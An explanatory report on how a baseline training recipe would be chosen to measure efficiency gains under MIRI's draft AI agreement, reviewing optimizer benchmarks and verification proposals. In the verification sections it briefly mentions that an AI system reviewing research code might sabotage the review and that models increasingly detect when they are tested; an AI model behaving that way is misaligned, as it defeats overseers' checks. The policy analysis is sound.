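# Choosing and updating the baseline training recipe for measuring gains from AI research

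## What a baseline recipe is and why a limit on research would need one

In machine learning research, a baseline is the established method against which researchers compare a new one to show progress. For language models, the baseline is a whole training recipe, which includes everything needed to repeat a training run, from the design of the model and its data to the amount of computing. Some proposals for governing AI would also give baselines a legal role, because they would limit research that makes training much more efficient. "Much more efficient" has no definite meaning until someone names the recipe that the new method improves on, and no regulator appears to have named one yet.

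A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training usually starts from random weights. The computer processes a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that come next in the text, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves them all slightly. It repeats this with new batches for many thousands of steps, or about a million in a large run.

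Comparisons between recipes mostly use two numbers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Validation loss is the model's average prediction error on text excluded from training, and lower is better. A loss of 3.3, in the usual units, means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 4%.

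### The parts of a recipe

Few developers of large models publish a full recipe, but the German consortium behind Soofi S, a German and English model, does. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) documents the model's training almost setting by setting.

The architecture is the layout of the function. Soofi S has 52 layers and 31.6 billion parameters, but it uses only about 3.2 billion of those parameters for any one token, because some layers send each token to only a few of their specialised sub-networks. The layout determines how much computation a training step takes and how much the model improves from it.

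Before any text reaches the model, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has 32,768 entries in *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an open project on search agents, and 151,643 in *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026), a study of scientific text as training data. The next part of the recipe is the training data. Soofi S was trained on about 27 trillion tokens. The first 20 trillion came from a broad mixture of web text, code, mathematics and other sources. The developers then switched to a higher-quality selection with more German, and finished with a short phase on very long sequences.

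The optimizer is the rule that turns the measured error into a change of the weights. AdamW has been the standard choice for years, and it is the baseline in most papers that propose a new optimizer. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, write its update for a single weight w at step t as:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · m(t) / (√v(t) + ε) − η · λ · w(t)

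Here m(t) is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and v(t) is a running average of their squares. A gradient is how steeply, and in which direction, the error changes as the weight changes. Dividing by the square root of v(t) gives smaller steps to weights whose gradients are large or erratic. The last term, called weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

The other symbols are hyperparameters, settings that people choose before training starts. The learning rate η sets the size of the steps, λ sets the strength of the weight decay, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. β1 and β2 set how far back the running averages go. Wen and colleagues also tuned the batch size, the number of warm-up steps over which the learning rate rises to its peak, and the maximum size of the gradient, so AdamW alone had eight settings to tune.

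Two recipes can use the same optimizer and still differ in learning rate, schedule and batch size. Soofi S was trained with AdamW. Its learning rate rose to 0.001 over 254 steps, stayed there for nearly all of the first 20 trillion tokens, fell to a hundredth of that value over the next 5 trillion, and then remained constant. Each step used about 25 million tokens. The 3-billion-parameter models in *Data Darwinism Part I* were also trained with AdamW, but their learning rate peaked at 0.0003 after a 2,000-step warm-up and did not decay, and their batches grew from about 4 million to 17 million tokens. A claim that a method "beats AdamW" therefore leaves most of the baseline recipe unspecified.

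The last part of the recipe is the scale of training. A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. For Soofi S, that is roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The training ran on up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips between late March and mid-May 2026.

A researcher with a complete recipe can change one part, keep the rest, and attribute the difference in results to the change. The developers in *Project Greenhouse* took nanochat, a public recipe for training language models, and changed only the learning rate and the schedule of batch sizes, keeping its model definition, optimizer and data pipeline. (nanochat already combines AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer that transforms the update of a whole weight matrix at once, so AdamW alone is no longer the obvious default.) For a similar reason, Droste and colleagues adopted the published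 architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged. They could then use Nvidia's model as a baseline and isolate the effect of the German and English data recipe.

### The gap that a cap on compute leaves

The best-developed proposals for restraining AI start by limiting training compute, since large training runs require thousands of expensive chips that inspectors can find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. By the rough estimate above, Soofi S would fall in the monitored range.

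A cap of this kind limits how much computing developers can use, but not how capable a model they can train with it. According to the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although both took about the same compute to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, can do 10^22 FLOP in a week, and a run just under that threshold would need no approval. This is why the draft agreement also restricts research, including research that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources" for building the most capable systems.

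How fast the gap opens is uncertain. The Epoch AI post collects estimates from about 1.1 to 300 times a year and calls the evidence shoddy. Its author's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Over that interval, the four years become anything from just over one year to almost seven. Limits on research may also be less necessary than Scher and colleagues suppose. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements helped mainly because compute was growing at the same time, so a hard cap on compute would by itself slow progress in methods. This argument weakens the case for limiting research but does not remove it, because the projection behind it still has training efficiency doubling about every 13 months at constant compute, compared with about 7 months with growing compute. Most of the gain at constant compute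 comes from a single change of architecture.

A legislator who accepts the case for limiting research has two broad options, which are to limit it by subject or by measured effect. A ban by subject, such as one on optimizer research, is easy to state but treats trivial adjustments and breakthroughs alike. A limit by measured effect would allow small improvements and restrict large ones. It would have to express the size of an improvement as a number, which requires a baseline to measure against.

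### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual number is the compute-equivalent gain. For a chosen validation loss L,

gain(L) = C_baseline(L) / C_new(L)

where C_baseline(L) is the compute with which the baseline recipe reaches L and C_new(L) is the compute with which the new method reaches it. If the baseline takes three times as much compute to get to the same loss, the gain is 3. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the gain as a function of compute, since it can change with the size of the run. The concept also works with other yardsticks than loss. Davidson and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), applied it to improvements that developers add after the main training. They looked for cases in which a smaller model with the improvement outperformed a larger one without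 it, and took the difference in training compute as the measure of the gain.

Measuring the gain from a training method takes several runs. Wen and colleagues trained models with well-tuned AdamW on different amounts of data, fitted a curve of loss against data for each model size, and trained the same models with a rival optimizer. They used the curve to estimate how much data AdamW would have needed to match the rival's loss, then divided that by the data the rival had used. Because the model size was fixed and both optimizers used nearly the same compute per step, this ratio of data is close to the ratio of compute.

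The numerator of the formula depends only on the baseline, so a worse baseline makes the gain larger. Suppose a baseline with hyperparameters tuned as carefully as the new method's reaches L with 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP. The same recipe with carelessly chosen hyperparameters takes 1.8 × 10^21, and the new method takes 0.9 × 10^21. Suppose also that the law restricts any method with a gain of 1.5 or more. All these figures are made up for illustration.

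| Baseline | Baseline compute (FLOP) | New method's compute (FLOP) | Gain | Verdict at a limit of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | 1.0 × 10^21 | 0.9 × 10^21 | 1.1 | Permitted |
| Untuned | 1.8 × 10^21 | 0.9 × 10^21 | 2.0 | Restricted |

The new method is the same in both rows. Its apparent gain is a factor of 2.0, but a factor of 1.8 comes from tuning that nobody did on the baseline. A discrepancy of that size is realistic, because Wen and colleagues got up to a twofold speedup by changing only the learning rate in a recipe that many optimizer papers had used as their baseline.

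A legal limit would also reverse the incentives of academic publishing, where a weak baseline makes a new method look better and researchers have little reason to use compute on improving the baseline. A laboratory that wanted its method's measured gain to stay below 1.5 would look for the strongest baseline. It might also tune its own method badly for the official test. If sloppy settings raised the new method's compute from 0.9 to 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, the measured gain would drop below 1 even against the well-tuned baseline, and a real improvement would look like a loss of efficiency. By this reasoning, a rule would have to prescribe the tuning effort for both the baseline and the new method.

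### How small differences in loss become large differences in compute

Researchers often publish losses at equal compute and convert them afterwards, and the conversion magnifies small errors. Text is partly unpredictable, so there is a floor E below which no model's loss can go. The part above the floor, the reducible loss, tends to fall as a power of compute C:

L − E = A · C^(−α)

where A and α are constants that researchers fit to their runs. Gundlach and colleagues, working with small modern transformers (the architecture behind nearly all current language models), used a floor of 1.9 and found α = 0.093. Solving for C shows that compute varies with the reducible loss to the power −1/α, here about −10.8. A reducible loss that is 1% lower is thus worth a factor of (1/0.99)^10.8, or about 11% more compute.

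These amounts are tiny in absolute terms. At a loss of 3.3, the reducible part is 1.4, and 1% of that is 0.014. Going from no gain to the hypothetical limit of 1.5 corresponds to a difference in loss of about 0.05. The tuned and untuned baselines in the table would differ by more than that, about 0.08, at equal compute.

Ordinary tuning changes losses by comparable amounts. In one search by Wen and colleagues, doubling the warm-up from 1,000 to 2,000 steps and halving the batch lowered the loss of a small model trained with AdamW from 3.298 to 3.263. With the floor and exponent from Gundlach and colleagues, that improvement is equivalent to about 30% more compute. The conversion is rough and gives only the order of magnitude, because the two groups used different data and tokenizers. By this estimate, two routine settings account for more than half of the distance to the limit.

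Estimates of the exponent vary. Gundlach and colleagues compare their value with one study that found 0.092 to 0.106 and another that found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different data. At 0.154, a 1% lower reducible loss is worth only about 7% more compute. A regulator could avoid the conversion by having the baseline trained at several sizes until it reaches L. This takes more training runs but removes the exponent as a possible point of dispute.

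Another weakness of validation loss as a legal measure is that it is only a proxy for what a model can do. Forethought says that probably the largest single leap in performance of recent years came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the training behind today's reasoning models. That training comes after the stage where researchers measure validation loss, and nobody has a clean curve of its gain against compute. A limit based on validation loss alone could miss that gain completely.

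### Three difficulties in choosing a baseline

Even with an agreed formula, the choice of baseline can cause problems. A baseline may be weak from the start, as in the table, or become weak as the field improves. If ordinary practice improves by a factor of 2 while the official recipe stays the same, a method that adds nothing to ordinary practice still has a measured gain of 2, and the rule restricts what everybody already does.

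Secrecy is another obstacle. Droste and colleagues observe that most open model releases include only the weights, not the data and recipes needed to reproduce them, and the leading companies publish even less. Suppose a company's internal recipe reaches L with 0.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and a new idea reduces that to 0.45 × 10^21. The gain is 1.1 when measured against the internal recipe, but 2.2 when measured against the public, well-tuned baseline of 1.0 × 10^21. The regulator would see the idea as a restricted breakthrough, while the company's engineers would see it as a modest adjustment. Without access to the internal recipe, the regulator could not tell which description was right.

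Replacing the baseline with a stronger recipe from time to time would keep it current, but each replacement changes which work is restricted. For example, five successive methods might each have a gain of 1.4 over the one before. If the regulator adopts each accepted method as the next baseline, all five stay under the limit of 1.5, and together they cut the compute needed to less than a fifth. If the baseline stays fixed, the second method has a gain of 1.96 and exceeds the limit, even though its gain over the first method is only 1.4.

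## A draft agreement that restricts research without naming a baseline

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a detailed agreement that would write a limit of this kind into law. MIRI is a nonprofit in California that expects superintelligence built with present methods to be catastrophic. The draft was published in November 2025 as an example for negotiators, with notes on every article. It would restrict research that makes training dramatically cheaper, but it contains no baseline recipe for measuring the saving.

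### What the agreement would limit

The agreement mainly limits training compute. It bans training above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval above 10^22 FLOP, and caps post-training, the further training of a finished model, at 10^23 FLOP. The cap also applies to new training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many are public. Nobody can recall the public copies, so Scher and colleagues aim to prevent large modifications to them.

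These numbers depend on how good training methods are. In their notes, the authors write that the permitted amounts of compute appear safe "at least when using AI algorithms from mid-2025". That phrase is the closest the document comes to dating a baseline. The authors would rather limit what models can do, but they limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

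Article VIII is meant to stop better recipes from producing more capable systems under a fixed cap. It restricts four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose systems, methods for training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, stays legal if it does not advance general capabilities. Restricted research is either controlled, so governments must monitor it, or prohibited, so they must stop it. A country may not fund, host, publish or teach prohibited research, so the classification of a new optimizer could determine whether a university course may cover it.

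The draft uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its reference for hardware. It measures the size of a computing cluster in H100-equivalents, each equal to the speed of one H100, 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. It has no comparable unit for training methods.

### Two wordings of the research limit

Article VIII exists in two versions. The version in the report by Scher and colleagues restricts improvements to training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the compute required. Both adverbs describe the size of a change, which has to be measured against a baseline.

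The report gives no figure for either adverb, but its argument for restricting research cites a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. It also cites an estimate that the transformer architecture alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A gain of 7.2 is presumably dramatic. The yearly fall is harder to classify because it may consist of many small improvements. If each gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1, about twelve of them would produce a threefold gain, and none would be dramatic on its own. Read literally, Article VIII could allow the gradual progress that the report gives as its first reason for restricting research.

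The draft's own notes describe a broader prohibition than the article does. According to the notes, it would have to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable, with no minimum size.

The other version is close to those notes. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. In this version, *Article VIII* restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would "improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". This wording also covers research that makes finished models cheaper to run. The article restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, whereas the report restricts such research only where it would advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification.

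Even without the adverbs, the rule needs a baseline, because a method can only be an improvement relative to another method. The website text refers to the methods behind frontier models, which companies mostly keep secret. In the earlier illustration, the new method needed slightly less compute than the well-tuned public baseline but nearly twice as much as the company's internal recipe, so the website's rule would restrict it if the baseline were the public one but not if it were the internal recipe.

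A rule against any improvement also makes small measurement errors more important. Two routine settings can cause an error of 30%. Under a limit of 1.5, an error of that size matters for methods fairly close to the limit. When every gain above 1 counts, the same error can reverse the verdict on almost any modest improvement.

The report's wording appears to be current. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, quotes it, and Scher and colleagues republished the report in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. The website's text is titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its *Article IV* has the same compute thresholds as the report, but its *Article III* creates different institutions, including an International Superintelligence Agency and a conference of all member states.

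A leftover definition also suggests that the report narrows an earlier text. The report defines "methods used to create frontier models", which covers architectures, optimizers, tokenizers, data and training algorithms. The website's Article VIII depends on that phrase, but the report's Article VIII does not use it.

### Who would draw the line

In the report's version, a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) runs the agreement day to day, and every member country sends a representative to its Research Controls division. The division decides which restricted research is controlled and which is prohibited. It answers researchers' questions about the boundaries and can change both the boundaries and the definition of restricted research. MIRI says the division "owns and updates these restrictions".

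Under Article III, the CTB's Director-General proposes changes, and any member of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, can veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can move the boundary of restricted research immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Changing the purpose of an article requires a formal amendment with the consent of every Council member. All parties meet every three years to review how the agreement is working.

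Article III lists the articles whose technical definitions the CTB may propose to change. The list omits Article VIII, even though Article VIII refers to Article III for its own revision. The notes show that Scher and colleagues intend the same procedure to cover research definitions, but in the current text, the thirty-day emergency change is the only procedure in Article III that mentions the boundary of restricted research.

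The draft does not discuss how its institutions would handle a baseline recipe, but some consequences seem to follow from the voting rules. Replacing an outdated recipe with a stronger one reduces the measured gain of new methods and so permits more research. Either government could veto the replacement, so disagreement between the two would leave the baseline fixed even if the rule called for regular updates. The emergency power would not help much, because it exists for cases where inaction is dangerous, and such an update loosens the rule.

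Articles III, IV and IX, where a reference recipe might be expected, do not contain one. Article III distributes powers. Article IV contains the compute thresholds and the approval procedure for large runs. Under Article IX, each country would create an agency that stays in contact with researchers, punishes violations and receives reports of accidental discoveries. The article also suggests interviews, employment checks and resident auditors. *Article IX* on the If Anyone Builds It website has nearly the same contents and also lacks a recipe. The report sets no numerical limit on gains and gives no procedure for measuring them. It leaves several definitions, such as that of an AI chip, to annexes that negotiators would write later, but Article VIII mentions no annex.

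Article XIII comes closest to measuring research gains. It lets the CTB test models trained within the limits, partly to learn what capabilities a given amount of compute can produce. If models trained with 10^23 FLOP became steadily better, the CTB would know that methods or data had improved. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers this kind of evidence too weak to prove a violation. Researchers cannot yet predict well how compute, data and algorithms translate into capabilities, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. An unexplained gain would only be a reason to investigate. It would also reflect every change in how the models were trained, so the CTB could not tell how much a single method had contributed.

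### A list of approved techniques

The draft also controls methods in a way that requires no measurement. Article IV instructs the CTB to maintain an AI Technique Whitelist, and developers may use only the listed techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP.

Before such a run, the developer's government reports it to the CTB and provides all the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the compute. The CTB decides in advance which small changes the developer may make during the run. Inspectors from the United States and China then check the code against the list at the data centre, and either country can withhold approval. If the code uses an unlisted technique, the run stops, and the technique is also evidence that somebody has done restricted research.

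Scher describes a looser version of this check, in which reviewers would confirm that every algorithm in the code was either previously known or irrelevant to frontier AI. Software could read the code and report only the findings that matter for compliance, which would protect trade secrets from foreign inspectors. He also suggests that AI systems screen all the research code of organisations likely to break the rules, such as today's leading AI companies. Inspectors would then need proof that the right review took place every time. Somebody might also trick the reviewing system, or the system might sabotage the review.

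Both versions fix the state of the art at some date. "Previously known" needs a cutoff date, and so does the whitelist, because the CTB has to decide which year's techniques to put on it. Scher and colleagues make the CTB responsible for the list but don't specify its contents or its date.

The choice of date could considerably change the effect of the compute thresholds. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The thresholds are based on mid-2025 algorithms. If the CTB instead filled its list with mid-2026 techniques, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match one that needed 3 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier. The CTB would then have to lower the threshold accordingly or leave the newest techniques off the list.

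A list of techniques also specifies less than a recipe does. AdamW would presumably be the same entry whether its learning rate was chosen well or poorly, although that choice can change the compute needed by a factor of 2. The CTB would have to decide how much detail to include in each entry. Routine tuning would require permission if entries included exact settings, but if they gave only names, developers could make large gains using only listed techniques.

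Four hypothetical changes to a run above 10^22 FLOP show how the list differs from a limit of 1.5 on the compute-equivalent gain. The list here contains technique names without settings.

| Change to the training run | Approved list | Measured limit of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Better learning rate for a listed optimizer, worth a factor of 2 over careless settings | Allowed | Restricted against an untuned baseline, permitted against a well-tuned one |
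| New optimizer with a gain of 1.1 | Barred until the CTB lists it | Permitted |
| New architecture with a gain of 7.2 | Barred until the CTB lists it | Restricted |
| New training method that makes a model easier to inspect, with no gain | Barred until the CTB lists it | Permitted |

The list treats the second, harmless-looking optimizer the same way as an architecture as important as the transformer. Scher's exemption for irrelevant methods might cover the inspection method, but a reviewer would have to judge whether that method is relevant. The limit based on measured gains separates large gains from small ones if someone has tuned the baseline properly.

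For large runs, the list still seems more practical. Inspectors already have the code, and reading it costs much less than training a baseline at several sizes. The list also prevents a developer from passing the check by tuning its own method badly, which a measured limit would allow.

The list is much less useful for small experiments, because nobody inspects code below 10^22 FLOP. Scher cites earlier work by Peter Barnett on the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large models released in 2024. About half of those innovations needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. The draft agreement lets people own up to sixteen such chips without monitoring. Inspectors reviewing code could therefore miss many discoveries until someone tried to use them in a large monitored run.

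Scientists working at that scale would still need to know whether Article VIII covers their research. They cannot learn this from the whitelist, because it governs what developers may use in large runs, not what anyone may study.

A list only postpones the question of a baseline. If the CTB never adds a technique, the list will eventually exclude methods that everyone knows, as any fixed baseline would. If the CTB considers additions, it will want to know how much compute each candidate saves, which requires comparing the candidate with a recipe made from techniques already on the list. Somebody has to choose and tune that recipe.

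### Why the authors leave the boundary open

Scher and colleagues present the whole draft as an illustration and call its numbers best guesses that need further study. They expect the categories of restricted research to change with the field, and they want the agreement to be able to cover kinds of AI that may replace today's. Their model for settling the boundary case by case is the United States' treatment of nuclear weapons information, which is secret by default even if a private company produces it. The National Nuclear Security Administration makes the everyday decisions about what the secrecy covers, and the Research Controls division would do the same for AI research.

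Later papers from MIRI do not resolve the question. Scher excludes the choice of which research to restrict from his study of verification, and Barnett writes that the exact scope of the restrictions is not his focus. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher had already acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

These are good reasons for not fixing every detail in a treaty, but they do not explain how the division would reach its decisions. The paper defends its compute thresholds by arguing that numerical caps are common in international agreements because they prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative language. That argument also counts against the wording of Article VIII, which uses "significantly" and "dramatically", because two rival governments would have to agree on what those words mean.

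One objection is that researchers would not know what they were allowed to do. Scher thinks penalties could plausibly include prison. He expects the effort going into frontier AI research to fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level once that research is illegal, though he calls the figure speculative. Supporters of the agreement intend that fall, but an unclear boundary would also deter people whose work is legal. Scher warns that badly implemented restrictions could damage research that the agreement does not cover.

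A group might develop a cheaper way to train models for reading hospital scans. Article VIII encourages this application, but the method might also make general-purpose models cheaper to train. The group could ask the Research Controls division, which has a duty to answer. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If each asked one question a year, the division would have to answer about 280 every working day.

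Scher proposes that high-risk organisations and researchers register their plans in advance, and that software screen the plans to keep delays short. This would prevent many accidental violations, but it would not make the division's answers consistent. For that, the division would need a common standard for deciding whether a new optimizer is a minor adjustment or a dramatic saving, which a published baseline and a numerical limit would provide.

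Even then, the group could not know its method's gain before testing the method. Scher concedes that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict, which limits what any advance review can achieve. The group could compare the method with the baseline only after the experiment, when it might already have made the restricted discovery. For such cases, Article IX requires every country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing inadvertent discoveries.

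## What a well-tuned baseline does to claimed optimizer speedups

Research on optimizers shows how much a comparison between a new training method and a baseline depends on the effort put into the baseline. Many papers have claimed that their new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but by 2025 few developers of large models had switched. Wen and colleagues suspected that the papers had often compared a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned AdamW. In September 2025 they published a test of eleven optimizers, including AdamW, using the same systematic search to find the best settings for each.

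### Eleven optimizers with equal tuning

Six of the eleven optimizers, among them AdamW, Lion and Mars, adjust each weight separately. Muon, Soap, Kron and Scion treat the weights of a layer as a matrix and transform the whole update at once. Sophia estimates the curvature of the loss. Wen and colleagues trained models with 130 million, 300 million and 520 million parameters, then used AdamW and a few strong alternatives to train models with 1.2 billion.

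Earlier optimizer papers typically tested only about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended by a widely used rule named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Wen and colleagues also tested two, four and eight times that ratio. Their longest runs at 1.2 billion parameters processed 193 billion tokens, which takes about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. MIRI's draft agreement would require approval only for runs at least about seven times as large.

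The search for settings had three stages. In the first, the team started from settings close to those in each optimizer's original paper and changed one hyperparameter at a time. They kept a new value only if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and they repeated the round until nothing improved. They did this for six combinations of model size and data. The second stage covered six more combinations, but only those settings whose best value had shifted with scale. For AdamW these were the learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size, and for Muon only the learning rate. In the third stage they fitted a formula for each of these settings:

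h(N, D) = α · N^(−A) · D^(−B) + β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the twelve earlier results. The team used the formula to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models, where a full search takes a lot of compute. They checked it with one full search at that size, for AdamW, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

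Many claims of large speedups relied on the recipe from OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper, which at least five later optimizer papers adopted. The recipe uses a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Changing only the learning rate made this baseline up to twice as fast, which is as large a speedup as was claimed for most of the new optimizers. Wen and colleagues used 0.008 for AdamW in their own search at 130 million parameters, about thirteen times as high, although the two setups also differ in other ways.

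| Optimizer | Earlier claim | Speedup over well-tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | Not significant below 0.5 billion parameters |
| Mars, Cautious | 2 | Below 1.2 on average |
| Muon | 2 | 1.3 to 1.4 on small models, about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Soap | 1.4 | 1.3 to 1.4 on small models, about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |

Soap's developers had made the most accurate claim, and they were among the few who had searched for the baseline's settings separately.

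At 1.2 billion parameters, even Muon's small remaining gain depends on which version of AdamW is the baseline. NAdamW, which adds a look-ahead step to AdamW's running average, was about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, so Muon had no significant lead over it. A regulator using NAdamW as its baseline would have measured a gain of about 1x for Muon, meaning almost no speedup. The finished models also scored almost identically on ten standard tests, averaging 67.15 for AdamW, 66.98 for Muon and 66.70 for NAdamW.

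Tuning optimizers equally well can require different settings for each. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so a shared value would have handicapped one of them. Small tuning mistakes can also be hard to notice. An earlier project report, *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, describes a run in which Soap's learning rate was twice its best value. Training remained stable overall, but Soap's lead over Mars disappeared.

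### Why comparisons have to wait for the end of training

Most recipes lower the learning rate towards zero in the last part of training. While the rate is high, the weights keep overshooting their best values, which adds to the loss. This extra loss disappears as the rate falls. Its size differs between optimizers and between settings, so the method with the lower loss halfway through training may finish with the higher loss.

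Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross several times as the learning rate fell. Even with a single optimizer, weight decay raised the loss early in training but lowered it at the end. They therefore recommend comparing only finished runs.

In an experiment for OLMo 2, an open language model, the Allen Institute for AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model with four peak learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.0012 (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). The higher rates gave a lower training loss at first, but the lowest rate eventually overtook them. The run at 0.0003 overtook the one at 0.0006 well after 200 billion tokens. After 300 billion tokens, the developers lowered each model's learning rate to zero over another 50 billion. The four losses became practically equal, though the loss for the lowest rate was very slightly higher.

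Which learning rate looked better in this experiment depended on when the two were compared. A rate of 0.0006 looked better than 0.0003 after 100 billion tokens and worse after 300 billion, but the choice hardly mattered once the learning rate had fallen to zero. It also hardly mattered in much longer runs, where the two rates led to scores of 73.8 and 73.9 on a set of multiple-choice tests after 2 trillion tokens and a final phase on high-quality text. The paper reports no twofold saving in compute, although some accounts of the experiment describe an apparent one that vanished after the decay.

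Wen and colleagues, by contrast, got a twofold speedup from changing the learning rate alone. The results probably differ because the GPT-3 recipe's rate was far from the best one for a small model, while the OLMo 2 rates all lay on a plateau of good values, as the OLMo 2 team suspects. The team lacked the resources to find the edges of the plateau, though a rate of 0.003 made training unstable.

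A checkpoint from the middle of a long run has a worse loss than a shorter run that has completed its own learning-rate decay. A regulator therefore can't reliably read both amounts of compute in a compute-equivalent gain off a single long run of each recipe. The baseline would need a separate finished run for every amount of compute on its curve, so the measurement takes more compute.

### A similar correction in 2021

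In 2019 a team introduced LAMB, an optimizer for training with very large batches, which let more chips work in parallel. They tested it on BERT, a language model from Google, and claimed that Adam could not match it once a batch exceeded 16,384 examples. Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, retuned Adam and got better results than LAMB's published ones. With batches of 32,768 and the same number of steps, Adam scored 91.58 on a reading-comprehension test and LAMB scored 91.48. On a schedule that began with batches of 65,536, Adam scored 91.04 and LAMB 90.58.

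Tuning was probably only part of the reason. The version of Adam in BERT's public code lacked a standard correction for the first training steps, and a programming error made the learning rate jump when its decay began. More than 3,000 copies of the code on GitHub contained that error. A regulator would therefore need to specify the baseline's code as well as its settings.

Nado and colleagues also examined LARS, a related optimizer for image recognition, and matched its results with Nesterov momentum, a much older method. Each method needed its own form of warm-up to reach the benchmark's required accuracy of 75.9%. Nesterov momentum reached a median of 75.92% with the warm-up that suited it and 75.79% with the one from LARS. LARS fell from 75.97% to 75.69% when it used the warm-up from Nesterov momentum. If the benchmark had prescribed either warm-up for both methods, one method would have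 missed the target.

### Newer evidence on the figure of 1.1

Researchers still dispute whether Muon's gain shrinks to 1.1. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found a speedup of about 1.4 over well-tuned AdamW at sizes from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They adjusted each optimizer's learning rate and weight decay for model size, using scaling rules they had worked out. When they scaled these settings incorrectly, the gain shrank quickly as models grew. They suspect that badly chosen settings for larger models explain most of the disagreement in the literature.

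The 2025 study does not rule out that explanation. It confirmed AdamW's settings at 1.2 billion parameters with a full search but took Muon's settings from the formula. If the formula worked less well for Muon than for AdamW, the comparison would understate Muon's gain.

A follow-up study, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), supports the lower figure. It again found a gain of about 1.1 for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, with a slightly different architecture. The researchers also proposed Hyperball, an addition to existing optimizers that holds the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant. With Hyperball, Muon's gain rose to between 1.2 and 1.3, and was larger in longer training runs.

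It is unclear whether Hyperball is a new method or a form of tuning. According to *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026), a modified learning-rate schedule for ordinary Muon reproduces Hyperball's training dynamics. If the schedule also explains Hyperball's lower final loss, a baseline search that included the schedule's shape could produce the same gain without Hyperball.

At larger scales, the comparisons are less controlled. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models at Nvidia with up to 72 billion parameters (8 billion active per token) on a trillion tokens or more. Those runs took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to need approval under MIRI's draft. Muon generally matched or outperformed AdamW, which makes it less plausible that Muon's advantage disappears altogether. Wen and colleagues had extrapolated from their runs that Muon would do slightly worse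 than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but their extrapolation was for much shorter training.

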